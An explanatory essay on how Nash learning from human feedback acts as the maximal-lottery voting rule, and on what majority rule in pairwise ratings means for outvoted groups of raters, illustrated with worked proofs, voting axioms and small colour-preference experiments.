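# Majority rule in maximal lotteries and what it does to minority groups of raters

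## Pairwise ratings, maximal lotteries and the preference game

Developers train chatbots partly on people's votes. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that raters mark. Raters often disagree. Suppose that 51% of them prefer response a and 49% prefer response b. The model could answer with a every time, with a about half the time, or with a third response that most people find acceptable but few love. The votes alone do not determine which of these is right, so the outcome depends on the training method, which acts as a voting rule even if its designers did not think of it as one.

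In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed a method (NLHF) that treats training as a game. Two versions of a model compete to produce the response raters prefer, and training aims for the point where neither could gain by changing. Without further constraints, that point is the outcome of a voting rule from the 1960s called the maximal lottery, under which the 51% get response a every time. The effect on the other 49% depends on how the rule works and on what one means by a minority.

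### From votes to a trained model

For a fixed prompt, the preference probability P(a ≻ b) is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers response a to response b. In the example, it is 0.51. If raters must pick one of the two responses, P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ a) add up to 1, and P(a ≻ a) is 1/2.

Nobody collects enough votes to measure P(a ≻ b) for every pair of responses a model might write, so Munos and colleagues train a preference model, a network that estimates it from the prompt and both responses. They suggest starting with a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then correcting it with human votes. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best fit equals the share of raters who prefer a to b.

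The more common pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), compresses the votes further. It fits a reward model, a learned function r that gives each response a single score. The link between scores and votes is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

A 51–49 split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.04. (With many responses in play, the fitted scores follow the Borda count, an old voting rule that can disagree with the majority.) Training then adjusts the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution π over responses to each prompt, to make this quantity as large as possible:

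average score under π − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, where training starts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the reference model's, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing departures from the reference model. The learned preferences are most accurate for responses like those the reference model writes, since raters typically saw responses of that kind, and developers may also already know that the reference model is safe. The strength of the penalty, τ, has a large effect on close votes. If the reference model produces a and b equally often and a scores 0.04 higher, RLHF raises the share of a to about 60% when τ is 0.1 and to about 98% when τ is 0.01. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026),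 warns that this effect can turn an error too small to notice in the scores into a large one in the policy.

### Margins, winners and cycles

The difference between the two sides of a vote is the majority margin, M(a, b) = P(a ≻ b) − P(b ≻ a). For the opening example the margins are tiny:

| Margin of row over column | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | +0.02 |
| **b** | −0.02 | 0 |

Swapping the two responses flips the sign, so half of any such table is redundant.

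With three responses there is more to see. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, imagine five people choosing a colour. Three of them rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. (The same five rankings, with letters for colours, appear in Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of voting rules that use chance.) Blue meets red and wins by three votes to two, blue meets green and wins by three to two, and all five people prefer red to green. Counted in votes, the margins are:

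| Margin of row over column | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue** | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Red** | −1 | 0 | +5 |
| **Green** | −1 | −5 | 0 |

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other response in head-to-head comparisons. It is named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such contests. In a table of margins, its row has only positive numbers outside the diagonal. Blue is the Condorcet winner in the five-rater example, though two raters rank it last and none rank Red last. The example is useful because voting rules that all sound reasonable treat it differently.

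Some votes have no Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the standard case, with three people:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | Red | Green | Blue |
| **Second** | Blue | Red | Green |
| **Third** | Green | Blue | Red |

Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. Each person ranks the colors consistently, but their combined preferences form a majority cycle. A reward model cannot reproduce this cycle, because red would need a higher score than blue, blue a higher score than green, and green a higher score than red. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as the decisive disadvantage of fitting scores to comparisons and the reason theorists began to work directly with the preference probabilities.

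### The maximal lottery

If no single response beats all the others, perhaps a mixture can at least avoid losing to any of them. In voting theory a lottery is a probability distribution over the options, so what a policy does on one prompt is a lottery over responses. To compare a lottery p with a lottery q, draw one response from each and work out the expected margin between the two:

Σ p(a) · M(a, b) · q(b), summed over all pairs a, b.

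A lottery p is maximal if this sum is non-negative for every q. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) call such lotteries "probabilistic Condorcet winners" in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*.

The same definition can also be stated in terms of a game. Two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice. If the first names a and the second names b, the second pays the first M(a, b), and a negative payment goes the other way. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric because both players have the same options and face the same margins. A maximin strategy is a lottery whose worst expected payoff, over everything the opponent might do, is as high as possible. That payoff cannot be above zero, because the expected margin against an opponent who plays the same lottery is exactly zero. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, applied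 to a symmetric game, guarantees that some lottery earns at least zero against every opponent. So the maximin strategies of this game are exactly the maximal lotteries, and every set of votes has at least one.

The three-person cycle is a convenient check. A player who always names red loses to green by a third of the vote, but a player who draws each colour a third of the time does better. Against an opponent who names red, drawing green wins by a third of the vote, drawing blue loses by a third and drawing red ties, so the average is zero. The average is also zero against blue and against green. Mixtures don't need a separate test, because the result against a mixture is an average of the results against the colours in it.

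A set of votes can have more than one maximal lottery, but this is rare. Brandl and colleagues note that there is always exactly one when the number of voters is odd and their rankings are strict. When two responses, a and b, tie exactly, every lottery between them is maximal, from always choosing a to always choosing b.

Germain Kreweras first described these lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, arrived at them independently and developed the theory. As Brandl and colleagues point out, Kreweras, unlike Fishburn, kept only the sign of each margin, so a 51–49 victory counted as much as a 99–1 victory. The definition above also keeps the size of the margin. The choice can change the proportions of a mixture but makes no difference when there is a Condorcet winner, whose margins are all positive either way.

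Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered the idea under other names. The most important for machine learning is the von Neumann winner, from *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) by Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues. They studied systems, such as search engines, that learn by showing a user two options and observing which one wins. They wanted a definition of the best policy that did not assume a Condorcet winner, so they chose a randomised policy that beats or ties every other. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) applied the von Neumann winner to training from human feedback and identified it with the maximal lottery. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls it the Minimax Winner.

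### The same rule as a training objective

Munos and colleagues start from policies. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the chance that a rater prefers a response drawn from policy π to one drawn from policy π′, averaged over prompts. NLHF looks for the policy with the best worst case:

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Two players who both use π* are in a Nash equilibrium: neither can do better by switching alone. Hence the name of the method.

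To see that π* is a maximal lottery, suppose first that raters are never indifferent. Then P(b ≻ a) = 1 − P(a ≻ b), and the margin is M(a, b) = 2P(a ≻ b) − 1. Doubling every payoff in a game and subtracting 1 does not change which strategy is best, so the game over preference probabilities and the game over margins have the same solution.

Ties need more care. If some raters are indifferent between a and b, write P(a ~ b) for their share. The three shares add up to 1, and a line of algebra gives

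M(a, b) = 2 · [P(a ≻ b) + ½ P(a ~ b)] − 1.

The players should compete over the quantity in square brackets. The main theorem of Maura-Rivero and colleagues is that the maximin policy is the maximal lottery if each indifferent rater counts as half a vote for each side. The half votes matter even when no rater is indifferent between two different responses, because a response always ties with itself. If that tie is scored as zero instead of one half, the best strategy in the 51–49 example becomes a mixture that gives the majority's response 49% of the probability.

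Real datasets seldom record indifference, because raters have to choose one of the responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this does no harm if indifferent raters choose each response equally often, since their votes then split evenly and no further correction is needed. The assumption fails if raters tend to choose whichever response comes first. The usual remedy is to shuffle the order.

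The equivalence holds for each prompt separately. The NLHF objective is an average over prompts, so a policy that can behave differently on each prompt does best by solving each prompt's game on its own. A group that loses the vote on one prompt therefore gets no extra weight on others.

The equivalence between the game's equilibrium and a maximal lottery also holds only without the penalty. In practice, NLHF penalises each player by τ times its distance from the reference model, much as RLHF does, and the resulting equilibrium is in general not a maximal lottery. Training also samples responses instead of listing them all. In Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, the current policy generates one response, and a blend of the current policy and the reference model generates another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the first response's chance of winning. For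 a policy small enough to store as a table of probabilities, they prove that after T steps the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the trained policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound grows without limit as τ approaches zero, so it covers only the penalised game. The method's target approaches a maximal lottery as the penalty goes to zero, but an actual training run will stop short of it.

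### Three meanings of "minority"

People who worry about majority rule in trained models may have quite different groups in mind.

In the plainest sense, a minority is the raters who are outvoted on a particular prompt because their first choice differs from the majority's. These are the 49% in the opening example and the two people who put red first in the five-rater example. *Complexities of Majority Voting* also uses the word for people who hold a particular preference on a particular issue, and warns against equating them with fixed ethnic, religious or class groups. Someone outvoted on a question about poetry may be in the majority on a question about tax.

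Others use "minority" to mean a group that cares unusually strongly. For example, 51 of 100 raters might find response a slightly better phrased, while the other 49 find it insulting. The preference probability is 0.51 whether or not the 49 were insulted. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that two populations can produce identical comparison data but differ in which response would do more good on average. No method that uses only these probabilities, including NLHF and RLHF, can tell the two populations apart.

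Some groups lose on prompt after prompt. Su (2019), in a thesis on whether democracy can be justified to people who constantly lose, calls such groups persistent minorities. Suppose 100 raters vote on 100 prompts, each vote splits 51–49, and the model always gives the response the majority prefers. If the split falls at random each time, every rater loses about 49 votes. If the same 49 people are always in the minority, they lose all 100 votes and the other 51 lose none. Both cases produce the same preference probabilities and the same trained policy. They differ only in who cast each vote, which the NLHF objective does not take into account.

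## Why a bare majority receives all the probability

When one response beats every other in head-to-head votes, the equilibrium of the preference game gives it all the probability, however small its lead.

### The proof

Write c for the Condorcet winner, so that P(c ≻ b) is above 1/2 for every other response b. Let a policy that always answers c play against an arbitrary policy π. The chance that c wins is an average over the responses π might give:

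P(c ≻ π) = Σ π(b) · P(c ≻ b), summed over all responses b.

The winner, c, ties against itself, which counts as 1/2, and has a higher than 1/2 chance of beating any other response. Its average against π is therefore at least 1/2, and is above 1/2 if π gives any probability to another response.

Always answering c therefore scores at least 1/2 against every opponent. No policy can guarantee more, so this is an equilibrium policy. It is the only one, because any other policy, even one that answers c 99% of the time, scores below 1/2 against always answering c.

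Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, also prove the converse, provided that no two responses tie. Suppose an equilibrium policy always gives the same response, y. Then y must score at least 1/2 against every other response, or the opponent would switch to one that beats it. Since there are no ties, y scores more than 1/2 against each of them and is therefore a Condorcet winner. An equilibrium with a single response thus exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. The no-tie condition holds if the number of raters is odd and each has a strict ranking.

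A response that beats every other response by majority vote receives all the probability, however much raters disagree about the rest. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a majority cycle: response 1 beats response 2 with 51% of the vote, response 2 beats response 3 with 51%, and response 3 beats response 1 with 54%. A fourth response beats the other three with 53%, 52% and 51%, so the equilibrium policy gives the fourth response every time.

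### A 51–49 split, step by step

Now take two responses, with 51% of raters preferring a. Let p be the probability that the model answers a. Its chance of winning depends on what the opponent does:

- if the opponent always answers a, it is 0.50p + 0.49(1 − p) = 0.49 + 0.01p;
- if the opponent always answers b, it is 0.51p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 + 0.01p.

The first line is always the lower of the two, so it gives the worst case. It rises in a straight line from 0.49 when the model never answers *a* to 0.50 when it always does, so the best policy is to always answer *a*.

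A model that copied the raters' proportions, answering a 51% of the time, would have a worst case of 0.4951. Dropping the minority's response altogether improves this by only about half a percentage point, but nothing in the objective offsets the gain, so a gives the best worst case when it receives all the probability. With a 99–1 split, the worst case would rise much more steeply with p (0.01 + 0.49p), but the result would be the same.

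Random dictatorship, by contrast, picks a rater at random and returns that rater's first choice. With 100 raters, the two rules compare as follows.

| Raters who prefer a | Share of a, maximal lottery | Share of a, random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100% | 99% |
| 51 | 100% | 51% |
| 50 | anything from 0% to 100% | 50% |
| 49 | 0% | 49% |
| 1 | 0% | 1% |

When 100 raters split 51 to 49 in favor of a, the maximal lottery always chooses a, but if two of the 51 switch to b, it always chooses b. When 99 raters favor a, 48 of them can switch and the lottery will still always choose a. Under random dictatorship, each rater who switches changes the probability of a by one percentage point, whatever the current split.

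The jump matters more because developers see only a sample of votes. Suppose 51% of a large population prefers a and a developer collects 2,500 independent votes on the pair. The sampling error in a's share is about one percentage point, as large as a's margin above 50%, so b will lead in roughly one such sample in six. An equilibrium policy for a sample where b leads always answers b.

### The colour experiments

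Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether training reaches these outcomes. They used the pretrained version of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, without instruction tuning. The prompt asked for a favourite colour and fixed the format of the answer, so the model only had to choose one word.

The raters were synthetic, each with a fixed ranking of the colours. To build a dataset, the researchers drew two colours at random, drew a rater, recorded which colour that rater preferred, and repeated this 2,048 times.

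The researchers trained one copy of the model with self-play preference optimisation (SPO), the algorithm from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In each round, the model produces several answers. Each answer's reward is its average chance of beating the others, and a reinforcement learning step then makes high-reward answers more likely. The researchers took these chances directly from the vote shares in the dataset, so they didn't need a learned preference model, which would have introduced errors.

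A second copy of Gemma went through ordinary RLHF on the same comparisons, with a third copy as the reward model. Both arms trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and neither had a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Synthetic raters | Result with SPO | Result with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Blue, almost always | Red, almost always |
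| The same raters, with only blue and red available | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Equal numbers rank red, green, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, red, green | Each colour about a third of the time | One colour every time (green in the run they plot) |

In the first row, the five-rater example, blue has three votes in five and SPO gives it nearly all the probability, as the proof predicts. The second row removes green without changing any rater's preference between blue and red, and SPO still settles on blue. RLHF switches from red to blue because its fitted scores follow the Borda count, which also includes red's wins over green when green is present.

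The three colours in the third row are in the same position, so there is no basis for a reward model to score one above another. Small random effects in training still make the scores differ, and the policy then puts all its probability on whichever colour scores highest, whereas SPO gives each colour equal probability.

These runs are better evidence about where training can end up than about which algorithm is better. The SPO arm trained for 30 epochs and the RLHF arm for four. The researchers also helped SPO explore by raising its bonus for varied answers and drawing a tenth of each batch uniformly from the three colours. Theory predicts the red result in the first row, so these differences don't make it suspicious, but comparing the algorithms would require matched settings.

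The experiments also used a clear majority of three to two. With three colours, each pair received about 680 of the 2,048 comparisons, which is more than enough to identify a 60% majority. If the split had been 51–49, a sample of that size would have put the wrong colour ahead about three times in ten. The experiments therefore support the claim that a clear majority receives all the probability, but the claim for a bare majority still rests on the proof.

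### Majority favourites and compromises

A Condorcet winner does not have to be the first choice of most raters, as Blue is in the five-rater example. Suppose raters judge three answers to a disputed political question: L argues for one side, R for the other, and C sets out a middle position. Forty percent rank them L, C, R, and another 40% rank them R, C, L. The remaining 20% put C first and split evenly between L and R for second.

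C beats L by 60 to 40, because everyone who favours R prefers C to L. It beats R by the same margin, because everyone who favours L prefers C to R. The equilibrium policy therefore always answers C, although only a fifth of the raters rank it first and none rank it last.

The votes do not reveal which kind of winner a model has settled on. Compare that population with a second one:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
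|---|---|---|
| **Rankings** | 40% L, C, R; 40% R, C, L; 10% C, L, R; 10% C, R, L | 30% C, L, R; 30% C, R, L; 20% L, R, C; 20% R, L, C |
| **C against L** | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| **C against R** | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| **L against R** | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| **Raters who rank C first** | 20% | 60% |
| **Raters who rank C last** | 0% | 40% |

The two populations have the same preference probabilities, so NLHF trains the same policy for both. That policy is a compromise in the first population, but in the second it always gives 40% of the raters their last choice. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that pairwise votes do not determine how many people rank each response first.

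A compromise is also less secure than the 60–40 figures suggest, because it loses all its probability once one side has a majority. Suppose that of 100 raters, 49 rank L, C, R, another 49 rank R, C, L, and two put C first. C wins both of its contests by 51 to 49 and receives all the probability. If the two raters in the middle switch to L, C, R, then L beats both C and R by 51 to 49 and receives all the probability instead. The model then always gives an answer that 49 people rank last, and never gives C, which is everyone's second choice.

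### What the axioms ask for

The best-known defence of majority rule for two options is a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. It concerns rules that either name a winner or declare a tie, and it has three conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike and both options alike, and if an option is tied or ahead, another vote for it must leave it the sole winner.

Only majority rule qualifies. If all voters count equally, only the vote totals matter, and if both options also count equally, equal totals must give a tie. One more vote for either option must then break the tie, and further votes for that option cannot undo its win.

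May's argument assumes that the result is a winner or a tie, but a policy can return probabilities instead. Brandl and colleagues point out that once probabilities are allowed, there are infinitely many reasonable rules for two options. Random dictatorship, for example, treats all voters equally and all options equally, and each extra vote for an option raises its probability. May's theorem is a good reason to let a rather than b win the 51–49 vote if one of them must win, but not to have the policy answer a every time.

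The number of satisfied raters gives some reason to prefer majority rule, but very little when the majority is bare. Brandl and colleagues mention a comparison from 1977 in which majority rule beat the proportional rule on expected voter satisfaction. If satisfaction means getting the response one prefers, then with a 51–49 split, always answering a satisfies 51% of raters, while answering in proportion satisfies 0.51² + 0.49², or 50.02%, on average. At 80–20 the figures are 80% and 68%.

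**Consistency.** The main theorem of Brandl and colleagues covers any number of options and allows lotteries. It shows that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies two axioms and some background conditions, such as that when there are only two options, one that everyone prefers wins outright.

Population-consistency requires that if a lottery is an acceptable outcome for each of two groups of voters, it is also acceptable for the two groups together.

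Two responses are variants of each other if every rater ranks them with no other response in between. Composition-consistency requires that adding a variant of a response b not change the probability of any response outside the set of variants. It also requires b and its variants to share b's original probability in the same proportions as they would if they were the only responses available.

Random dictatorship satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. Suppose 50 raters rank b₁, b₂, a, another 20 rank a, b₁, b₂, and the last 30 rank a, b₂, b₁. Between the variants b₁ and b₂ alone, the raters split 70–30, so composition-consistency requires random dictatorship to divide their combined 50% into 35% for b₁ and 15% for b₂. It instead gives b₁ the whole 50%, because every rater who prefers b₂ to b₁ ranks a first.

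Composition-consistency also forces a rule to give all the probability to a response that only 51 of 100 raters prefer. Suppose a rule gives the majority's response some share λ of the probability in any two-way vote that splits 51–49. Suppose also that 51 raters rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, and the other 49 rank them c, b, a.

1. Treat a and b as variants. Together they beat c by 51 to 49, so they receive λ. Within the pair, a beats b by 51 to 49, so a receives λ of that share, which is λ².
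2. Treat b and c as variants instead. Then a faces a single opponent, wins by 51 to 49, and receives λ.
3. The two answers must agree, so λ² = λ, and λ is either 0 or 1.

With λ = 0.51, a would get 26% by the first route and 51% by the second. λ is 1 and not 0 because the 100 raters can be divided into 98 who are evenly split between a and b and two who both prefer a. Always answering a is acceptable for the tied group, by symmetry, and for the pair. Population-consistency then makes it acceptable for all 100.

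How persuasive this is depends on the middle response, b. Everyone ranks b next to a and also next to c, so the axiom treats b as a variant of both, even though a and c are at opposite ends of every ranking. That is natural if the variants are paraphrases, but much less so if a and c are opposing political answers and b is a compromise between them.

Language models can word the same answer in many ways, so protection against paraphrases matters a great deal, but it does not require the full axiom. A weaker condition, cloning-consistency, keeps only the first half, that variants of b must not affect other responses. Random dictatorship satisfies it. Brandl and colleagues show that adding Condorcet-consistency, the requirement to choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, still leaves maximal lotteries as the only rule. But someone who doubts that a response preferred by 51% of raters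 should receive 100% of the probability is unlikely to accept that requirement as a premise.

**Arrow's conditions.** Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, reach maximal lotteries from another direction. Kenneth Arrow had shown in 1951 that if a group must rank three or more options without cycles, two modest conditions leave only dictatorship. Brandl and Brandt allow cycles in the group's preferences and let the group choose mixtures. They then ask for three things:

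- Pareto optimality: if every rater likes one mixture at least as much as another, and someone likes it more, the group must prefer it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's comparison of mixtures of certain responses must depend only on how raters compare mixtures of those responses.
- Anonymity: it must not matter which rater holds which preferences.

Only one way of forming group preferences meets the conditions, and the mixtures it ranks highest are the maximal lotteries. The result assumes that a rater prefers one mixture to another if a draw from the first is more likely to be the better of the two draws, regardless of how much better it is.

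On that account, random dictatorship satisfies anonymity but fails Pareto optimality. (The independence condition applies to a full set of group preferences, and random dictatorship supplies only a single mixture.) In Population 1 it returns L 40% of the time, C 20% and R 40%. Someone who ranks L first finds this draw better than C 40% of the time and worse 40% of the time, and so is indifferent between the draw and always answering C. The same is true of those who rank R first. The fifth of raters who rank C first strictly prefer always answering C, so the switch would benefit them without anyone objecting. A rater who loves L and dislikes C nearly as much as R would object, but the assumption about mixtures excludes such preferences.

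This argument fails when there are only two responses, because the 49% do object to always answering a. In that case, the all-or-nothing outcome comes from Brandl and Brandt's definition of a choice function, which must select one of the two outcomes, select the other, or accept every mixture of them. This definition excludes any rule that picks 51–49 as the single best mixture, even before Pareto optimality or anonymity is applied. The axioms then determine that the majority's response is selected. They give a serious reason to side with the majority if one side must receive all the probability, but a much weaker reason to think that one side must receive all of it.

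### How close is a tie?

Kim and colleagues' main objection concerns the case of two responses. If one group has a share of 1/2 + ε and the other 1/2 − ε, the policy gives all the probability to the larger group's response, however small ε is. They argue that this misrepresents the raters and is fragile, since a slight change in ε from positive to negative reverses the policy completely. They propose making a response's probability depend on the size of the group that ranks it first.

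Fragility alone is not a decisive objection to maximal lotteries, because any rule that always picks a single response must switch somewhere between unanimous support for a and unanimous support for b. The danger comes more from noisy data and a few honest changes of mind than from lying, since Brandl and colleagues note that voters cannot manipulate maximal lotteries when there is a strict Condorcet winner.

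The complaint about representation is harder to answer for a chatbot than for an election, because a city can have only one mayor, while a model answers similar prompts many times and could vary its answers. Brandl and colleagues recommend lotteries for decisions that recur often, such as where coworkers should have lunch. But they would randomise only when no option beats all the others, and they defend this as Condorcet's own view of when a vote has no clear winner. Kim and colleagues think a vote can also be too close to justify giving one side all the probability. The axioms do not settle this disagreement, because the ones that exclude a 51–49 mixture are already based on Condorcet's view.

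Using a reward model instead of the preference game would not help the 49% here. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, RLHF also gives a all the probability because a scores slightly higher. Kim and colleagues therefore object to both methods, and in the colour experiment with only blue and red, both settled on the majority's colour. Liu and colleagues prove that the two methods agree for any number of responses when the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, since the response with the highest score then beats every other. When the votes do not fit, the methods can settle on different responses, as they did once green was available, but each still settles on one. With the penalty, both methods raise a response's probability gradually as its share of the votes grows, instead of jumping at 50%.

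## When the model mixes responses, and whose preferences the mixture reflects

A policy trained by NLHF can give several responses to the same prompt for two reasons. Majority preferences may form a cycle with no Condorcet winner, which makes the equilibrium a mixture. The penalty for moving away from the reference model may also keep the policy from fully adopting the majority's response. An outvoted group benefits from a cycle only if the cycle includes a response it likes, and from the penalty only if the reference model already gave such a response.

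### How often a Condorcet winner exists

Liu and colleagues argue that NLHF preserves minority preferences without explicit regularisation. Without ties or a penalty, the policy must mix responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner. They prove that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows.

The proof needs an assumption about how raters form their rankings. In the Luce model, every response has a positive weight. A rater picks a first choice at random, with chances proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on down the list. All raters do this independently and with the same weights. If the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, a case that voting theorists call impartial culture. For n responses and a fixed number m of raters, with weights that stay within fixed bounds, the probability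 that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. The rate is n^(−1/2) for three raters, n^(−2/3) for five and 1/n for any even number. Sauermann had established it in 2022 for equal weights and an odd number of raters. Liu and colleagues extend it to unequal weights.

A rough calculation for three raters with equal weights shows where the exponent comes from. A response is the Condorcet winner if no rival ranks above it in two of the three lists. Suppose it is about k-th in each list. A given rival is above it in two particular lists with probability about (k/n)², so roughly 3k²/n rivals beat it, and it has a real chance of winning only if k is no larger than about √n. A given response is in the top √n of all three lists with probability n^(−3/2). There are n responses, so the probability that one of them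 is a Condorcet winner is about n^(−1/2).

When three raters rank three responses, there is still usually a Condorcet winner, because only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle. The chance of a winner falls to about 26% with 100 responses and 0.3% with a million. A language model can produce far more than a million different texts, so the theorem looks highly relevant.

But the theorem's result depends heavily on holding the number of raters fixed while the number of responses grows. Under the Luce model, the probability that a random rater prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The response with the largest weight therefore beats every other response in the population as a whole, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The cycles appear only in the votes of a small panel.

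Suppose one response has weight 2 and a million others have weight 1. Two thirds of the population prefer the first response to any given rival. A panel of three raters will almost certainly have no Condorcet winner. With a panel of 1,001, the chance that the favourite loses even one of its million contests is below one in a trillion. What the small panel's mixture reflects is mostly the luck of who was on the panel. NLHF is supposed to use the preference probabilities of the population, and in this population an accurate preference model would lead it to give a single response. (If all the weights are equal, every pair ties in the population and every policy is an equilibrium.)

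Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the numbers of raters and responses grow together. They also caution that raters usually compare only a few responses and that developers stop training before it converges. Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations, which don't establish how often real raters' preferences lack a Condorcet winner.

### A group of 40% that gets nothing

But if the population really has no Condorcet winner, Liu and colleagues observe that, without ties, the mixture contains at least three responses. A mixture of only a and b, where a beats b, can't be an equilibrium. Against this mixture, a ties with itself and beats b, so it scores above 1/2, and a player could do better by always answering a.

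Here "preserving" diverse preferences means only that several responses have positive probability. It does not matter whose responses they are. Consider four responses and the following population:

| Share of raters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b |
| 20% | a₂ | a₃ | a₁ | b |
| 20% | a₃ | a₁ | a₂ | b |
| 20% | b | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
| 20% | b | a₃ | a₂ | a₁ |

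Responses a₁, a₂ and a₃ each beat b by 60 to 40. They also form a cycle in which a₁ beats a₂, a₂ beats a₃ and a₃ beats a₁, each time by 60 to 40, because the raters who favour b split evenly on each of these pairs. The equilibrium policy gives a₁, a₂ and a₃ a third of the time each and never gives b, which would win only 40% of its comparisons against the mixture.

Response b is the first choice of twice as many raters as any other response. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are three wordings of one answer to a political question and b is the opposing answer, the policy varies the wording but never gives b. Halpern and colleagues describe the mixture over a cycle as a record of unresolved disagreement. In this population, the mixture reflects the disagreement about wording but omits the larger disagreement about the political question.

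The result does not depend on the 40% figure. If 49% of raters favoured b, it would still get zero probability, and if 51% did, it would get probability 1.

The Luce model makes such a population very unlikely, because it has no blocs. If raters rank independently and with the same weights, 40 out of 100 will hardly ever put a response first while the other 60 put it last. Liu and colleagues have one result that allows for blocs. Slightly fewer than half of the raters (up to 49 out of 101, for example) may have any rankings, even coordinated ones, as long as the rest follow the Luce model independently of them. Condorcet winners still become rare as the number of responses grows. This extends the claim that the policy mixes to populations with blocs, but it doesn't guarantee a bloc a place in the mixture. In the example above, the majority is scattered and the policy mixes, but the bloc's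 first choice gets no probability.

### The Smith set

Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, an equilibrium policy gives no probability to any response outside the Smith set. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set. In the example it consists of a₁, a₂ and a₃, so b gets no probability. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response.

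The proof is short. Take a policy that gives some probability to outside responses and some to members of the Smith set, and let it play against an opponent that uses only the policy's Smith-set responses, in the same relative proportions. When the policy gives a response from the Smith set, it scores 1/2 on average, because it is playing against a copy of that part of itself. When it gives any other response, it scores below 1/2. Its overall score is below 1/2, so it cannot be an equilibrium. (If the policy gives no Smith-set responses at all, any member of the set beats it.)

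A response that loses 51–49 to every member of the Smith set therefore gets zero probability, just as one that loses 99–1 does.

A response can also belong to the Smith set and still be left out of the mixture. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a single cycle, so all four belong to the set. The fourth response gets two thirds of the vote against the first but only a third against the second and the third. It wins only 4/9 of comparisons against an even mixture of the first three, and the equilibrium leaves it out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria of this kind may overlook some preferences, and they call for better methods.

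Even the groups whose responses do get probability should not expect shares that match their size. Take the three-colour cycle again, with groups of different sizes in place of Ana, Bob and Carla:

| Ranking | Share of raters | Probability of the group's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green | 45% | 60% (red) |
| Blue, green, red | 35% | 10% (blue) |
| Green, red, blue | 20% | 30% (green) |

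Red beats blue by 65 to 35, blue beats green by 80 to 20, and green beats red by 55 to 45. In a three-way cycle, a response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Blue has a low probability because the margin between green and red is small. The group that favours blue is nearly twice as large as the group that favours green, but green is three times as likely to be the answer. The probabilities are set so that every colour breaks even against the mixture, and the calculation does not use the number of people who put each colour first.

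### Mixing that comes from the penalty

The penalty for moving away from the reference model, with strength τ, makes the policy mix even when there is a Condorcet winner. To find the equilibrium, fix the opponent's policy π′ and ask what the other player should do. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) · P(y ≻ π′) − τ · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), summed over all responses y.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must make no difference. This requires P(y ≻ π′) − τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to have the same value for every response y. Solving for π(y), and using the fact that both players have the same policy at equilibrium, gives

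π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The policy π appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation defines π only implicitly. Exactly one policy satisfies it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) calls this policy the fixed point that every NLHF algorithm is meant to reach.

With two responses, the condition becomes an explicit formula. Whatever the policy is, the scores of a and b against it differ by P(a ≻ b) − 1/2, so

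π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((P(a ≻ b) − 1/2)/τ).

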